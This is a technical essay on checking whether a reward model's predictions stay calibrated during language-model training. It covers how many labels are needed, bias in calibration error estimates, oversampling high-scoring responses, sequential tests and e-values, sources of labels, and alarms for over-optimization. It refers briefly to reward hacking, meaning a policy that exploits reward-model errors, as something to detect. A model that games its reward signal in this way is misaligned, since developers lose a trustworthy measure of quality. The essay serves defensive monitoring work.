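On hard math problems, the judge in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* predicted a success rate of 0.28 when the true rate was 0.17. If the true rate had been 0.28, the rate observed in 100 labels would fall within 0.09 of the prediction in 95% of samples, so a gap of 0.11 is large enough to detect. But chance can shrink the observed gap, so a check with 100 labels would catch this error only about 72% of the time.

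A calibration check needs fewer labels when the forecasts are informative, because q is then usually close to the outcome and q − Y varies less. The variance of q − Y is the Brier score minus the squared gap. In the same judge's main training run, the Brier score was 0.077, so 100 labels would have given an interval of about ±0.05. The table shows how many labels are needed to detect a gap 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate for a single check.

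| True gap | Labels if every forecast is near 50% | Labels if forecasts are as informative as the math judge's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 200 | 60 |
| 0.05 | 780 | 230 |
| 0.02 | 4,900 | 1,460 |

Preference forecasts are usually closer to the middle column, since people often disagree. These numbers assume one response per prompt. If the errors on eight responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, labeling all eight provides only as much information as 1.8 independent labels.

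### Why ECE is a poor alarm in small samples

ECE averages absolute gaps, so chance errors in different bins add up instead of canceling. If a perfectly calibrated reward model's probabilities are spread evenly over ten bins, its measured ECE will be about 0.10 with 100 labels and about 0.03 with 1,000. If every stated probability were 5 points too high, the expected ECE with 100 labels would rise only to about 0.11, while the expected signed gap would rise from 0 to 0.05.

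In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, with 200 examples each time. The ECE was consistently well above zero. They found that this bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models, which means an alarm based on ECE would be most biased in healthy runs. Using bins with equal numbers of examples reduces the bias.

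*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) analyzes a correction from weather forecasting that subtracts the amount expected by chance from each bin's squared gap. This amount is f(1 − f)/(m − 1), where f is the observed frequency and m is the number of labels in the bin. For the 100 invented preference pairs, the correction lowers the average squared gap from 0.0112 to 0.0046, so chance could explain more than half of the apparent miscalibration. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) recommends the corrected version for statistical tests, because tests using the uncorrected version reject well-calibrated models too often.

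Binning can also hide errors, since overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin cancel. In one of Kumar and colleagues' experiments, a classifier's calibration error appeared to be 0.02 with 15 bins but was at least twice that with finer bins. The signed gap can hide even more error because it puts all pairs in a single bin, so a developer should also compute this gap separately for high-scoring responses.

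### Extra labels for the highest scores

A random sample contains few of the high-scoring responses that optimization favors. Suppose a developer can collect 200 labels and the policy wins about half of its comparisons. A random sample would put about 20 labels in the top tenth of scores, which gives an interval of ±0.22 for that group. Taking 100 labels from the top tenth and 100 from the rest narrows this interval to ±0.10, while the interval for the overall gap widens only from ±0.07 to ±0.09.

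The overall gap then needs weights that undo the oversampling:

overall gap = 0.1 × (gap in the top tenth) + 0.9 × (gap in the rest).

If the gap is 0.30 in the top tenth and 0.02 in the rest, the weighted average gap is 0.048. An unweighted average of the 200 labels would give 0.16 and could set off a false alarm.

For best-of-n, the developer should label the responses that the system selects. In the earlier example where the reward model overrates 0.1% of responses, a random sample of 1,000 can easily miss all the overrated ones, but ten responses selected at n = 1,000 would almost certainly include several.

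### Checking more than once

Each time a developer repeats a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm rises. Medical statisticians studied this problem in clinical trials. McPherson showed in 1974 that ten unadjusted tests on accumulating data raise that chance to nearly 20%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the chance for different numbers of tests and the stricter thresholds that keep it at 5%.

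Pocock's tests reuse all earlier data, so their results are correlated. If a developer tests only the newest labels at each checkpoint, the tests are independent, and the chance of at least one false alarm is higher for the same number of tests.

| Checks | False alarms, accumulating labels | Corrected threshold | False alarms, new labels only | Corrected threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
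| 5 | 14% | 1.6% | 23% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.1% | 40% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% | 64% | 0.26% |

For a dozen independent checks, the corrected significance threshold is about 0.4% per check. The interval at each check must then be 46% wider, unless the developer collects about twice as many labels to keep the width the same.

These corrections require the developer to fix the number of checks in advance, which is awkward if a run may be extended. A confidence sequence avoids this by giving an interval after each label, with a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true value. As *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains, an ordinary interval's 95% guarantee holds only at a single sample size. Confidence sequences go back at least to Darling and Robbins in 1967, and a related test to Wald in 1945.

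Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give a simple formula. For the signed gap after t labels, it becomes

gap ± 0.85 · √[(log log(2t) + 0.72 · log(10.4/α)) / t],

where α is the chance that any interval is wrong. With α = 0.05, this gives ±0.20 after 100 labels and ±0.10 after 400, about double the width of ordinary intervals. In return, the developer can check after every label and stop at any time. Howard and colleagues also offer tighter versions that are harder to compute.

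Podkopaev and Ramdas build an alarm from such bounds in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021). It goes off when the lower bound on a model's current error exceeds the upper bound on its original error plus a tolerance, which keeps harmless changes from setting it off. In a test on distorted handwritten digits, only one distortion, which moved the digits within the image, consistently raised the error enough to set off the alarm. The method works for any bounded measure of error, including the Brier score and the signed gap, and labels may arrive late or in batches.

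### Betting against the reward model

Another kind of sequential test works like a series of fair bets. A developer starts with one unit of imaginary money and multiplies it after each label by

1 + λ(q − Y),

where λ is the size of the bet. If the reward model is calibrated, the expected multiplier is 1, so the bets make no money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. If the reward model is overconfident, the money tends to grow.

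Suppose every forecast is 0.28, the true rate is 0.17 and λ is 0.5. Each failure multiplies the money by 1.14 and each success multiplies it by 0.64. Failures are common enough that the money typically reaches 20 units after about 90 labels. The developer can check the total after every label.

Statisticians call the running total an e-value. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) used e-values to test weather forecasts. In simulations, the e-value tests detected miscalibration about as well as tests that allow only one look at the data. *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (2022) applies e-values to forecasts of yes-or-no outcomes, the type a reward model makes. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) derives confidence sequences from the same idea.

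All these methods can react slowly if the reward model becomes overconfident late in the run. If the gap is 0 for ten checks and 0.20 at the eleventh, the average over all the labels is only 0.018. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every check and keeping the old ones running. This weakens the guarantee against false alarms. With tests at the 5% level, the first false alarm comes after at least 20 checks on average, but a long enough run may have one.

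### People, exact checkers or a stronger judge

The best source of labels depends partly on the task. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, describe human evaluation as costly and noisy. Exact checkers, such as answer keys and unit tests, give clear results but work only where a reference answer or specification exists. Judge models that write a critique work on more tasks than exact checkers but are slower than reward models that only output a score.

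| Source | Cost | Delay | Errors it may share with the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | High | Longest | Biases in the human comparisons used for training |
| Exact checker | Very low | Usually seconds | Few, but it can miss flaws outside its test |
| Stronger judge | Low to moderate | Seconds to minutes | Preferences for length, format or confident tone |

If an exact checker exists, it can label every response, so the number of labels hardly matters. But its labels are uninformative if the policy always fails. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, a 1.5-billion-parameter model passed none of the tests on a programming benchmark, so every response got the same label.

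Human labels for a checkpoint may arrive after training has produced several more. Pocock describes the same problem in cancer trials, where new patients enter while doctors wait to see how earlier ones respond. A developer who uses human labels should save every checkpoint until they have checked its calibration.

Careless labeling can also make a reward model look overconfident. If people truly prefer the policy's response 90% of the time but annotators record the wrong choice in 20% of cases, the measured win rate is 74%. A reward model that correctly predicts 90% would then appear 16 points too high. The developer should use the same annotators and instructions at every check, including one at the start of training, so that these errors don't look like a change in the reward model.

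### Separating a judge's noise from the reward model's error

A single judge's mistakes can look like errors shared by all the reward models. Suppose five reward models correctly score a response 5, but the judge gives it a 4. All five models then seem to overrate the response by 1.

If e is the error of the reward models' average score and η is the judge's error, the measured error is e − η. When e and η are independent, the variance of the measured error is Var(e) + Var(η), so the judge's noise makes it larger than Var(e).

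*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* corrects this with two judges. Instead of squaring one measured error, it multiplies the errors measured with each judge:

average of (e − η₁)(e − η₂) = Var(e).

The noise terms drop out if all the errors average to zero and the judges' errors are unrelated to each other and to e. If both judges dislike the same good responses, their shared error stays in the estimate. If they overrate the same lists as the reward models, the estimate misses part of the reward models' error. An answer key and a person are therefore a better pair of judges than two similar language models.

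The same calculation works for preference labels if two annotators judge each pair independently. Suppose the reward model assigns a probability q of 80% to one response being preferred, and the true probability is 60%. With one label Y, the average of (q − Y)² is 0.28, of which 0.24 is disagreement among people. With two labels, Y₁ and Y₂, the average of (q − Y₁)(q − Y₂) is 0.04, the squared error of the model's probability. However, estimating that average to within 0.02 would take about 740 pairs, each labeled twice.

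The signed gap doesn't need the two-judge correction, because a judge's noise averages out if the judge is too generous as often as too harsh. A second judge is useful mainly for measuring how much the reward model's errors vary between responses.

### Is it better to measure quality directly?

A developer could instead use the same labels to track the policy's win rate against the reference, which detects a decline more directly but also takes many labels. They would need about 1,400 labels at each of two checkpoints to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 65%. Even exact evaluations fluctuate. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* reports accuracies of 74.85% and 73.90% from two evaluations of the same checkpoint, each with 2,000 answers.

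The signed gap can give an earlier warning than the actual win rate if quality levels off before it falls. Suppose the predicted win rate rises from 70% to 85% while the actual rate stays at 70%. The actual rate alone would show only a pause, but 100 labels would be enough to detect the 15-point gap. The same gap would appear if the predicted rate rose to 90% and the actual rate to 75%, and stopping then would be a mistake because quality would still be improving. A growing gap is therefore a better reason to collect more labels than to end the run.

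Comparing predictions with outcomes also shows where the reward model fails, for example on code or on the responses it scores highest. A developer can then refit the model's probabilities for those responses or collect training comparisons of similar ones. Win rates alone would show that the policy does badly on code, but not whether the reward model had predicted this.

Developers can also use labels to check whether further optimization is likely to help. In the idealized model of training, quality peaks when higher-scoring responses to a prompt stop being better on average than lower-scoring ones. To test this, a developer could have the current policy write eight responses to each prompt, then ask annotators to compare the highest-scoring one with a random one of the other seven. If they prefer the highest-scoring response 60% of the time, further optimization would probably still improve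 quality. A result clearly below 50% would suggest that further optimization is about to reduce it. With 400 prompts, the interval is about ±5 percentage points.

No published study appears to have used this comparison as an alarm during training, although the similar comparison by Gui and colleagues worked well on fixed sets of responses. The alarm could fail if the policy learns some high-scoring responses more easily than others. It depends only on how the reward model ranks responses, so it would work equally well if the reward model were badly calibrated.
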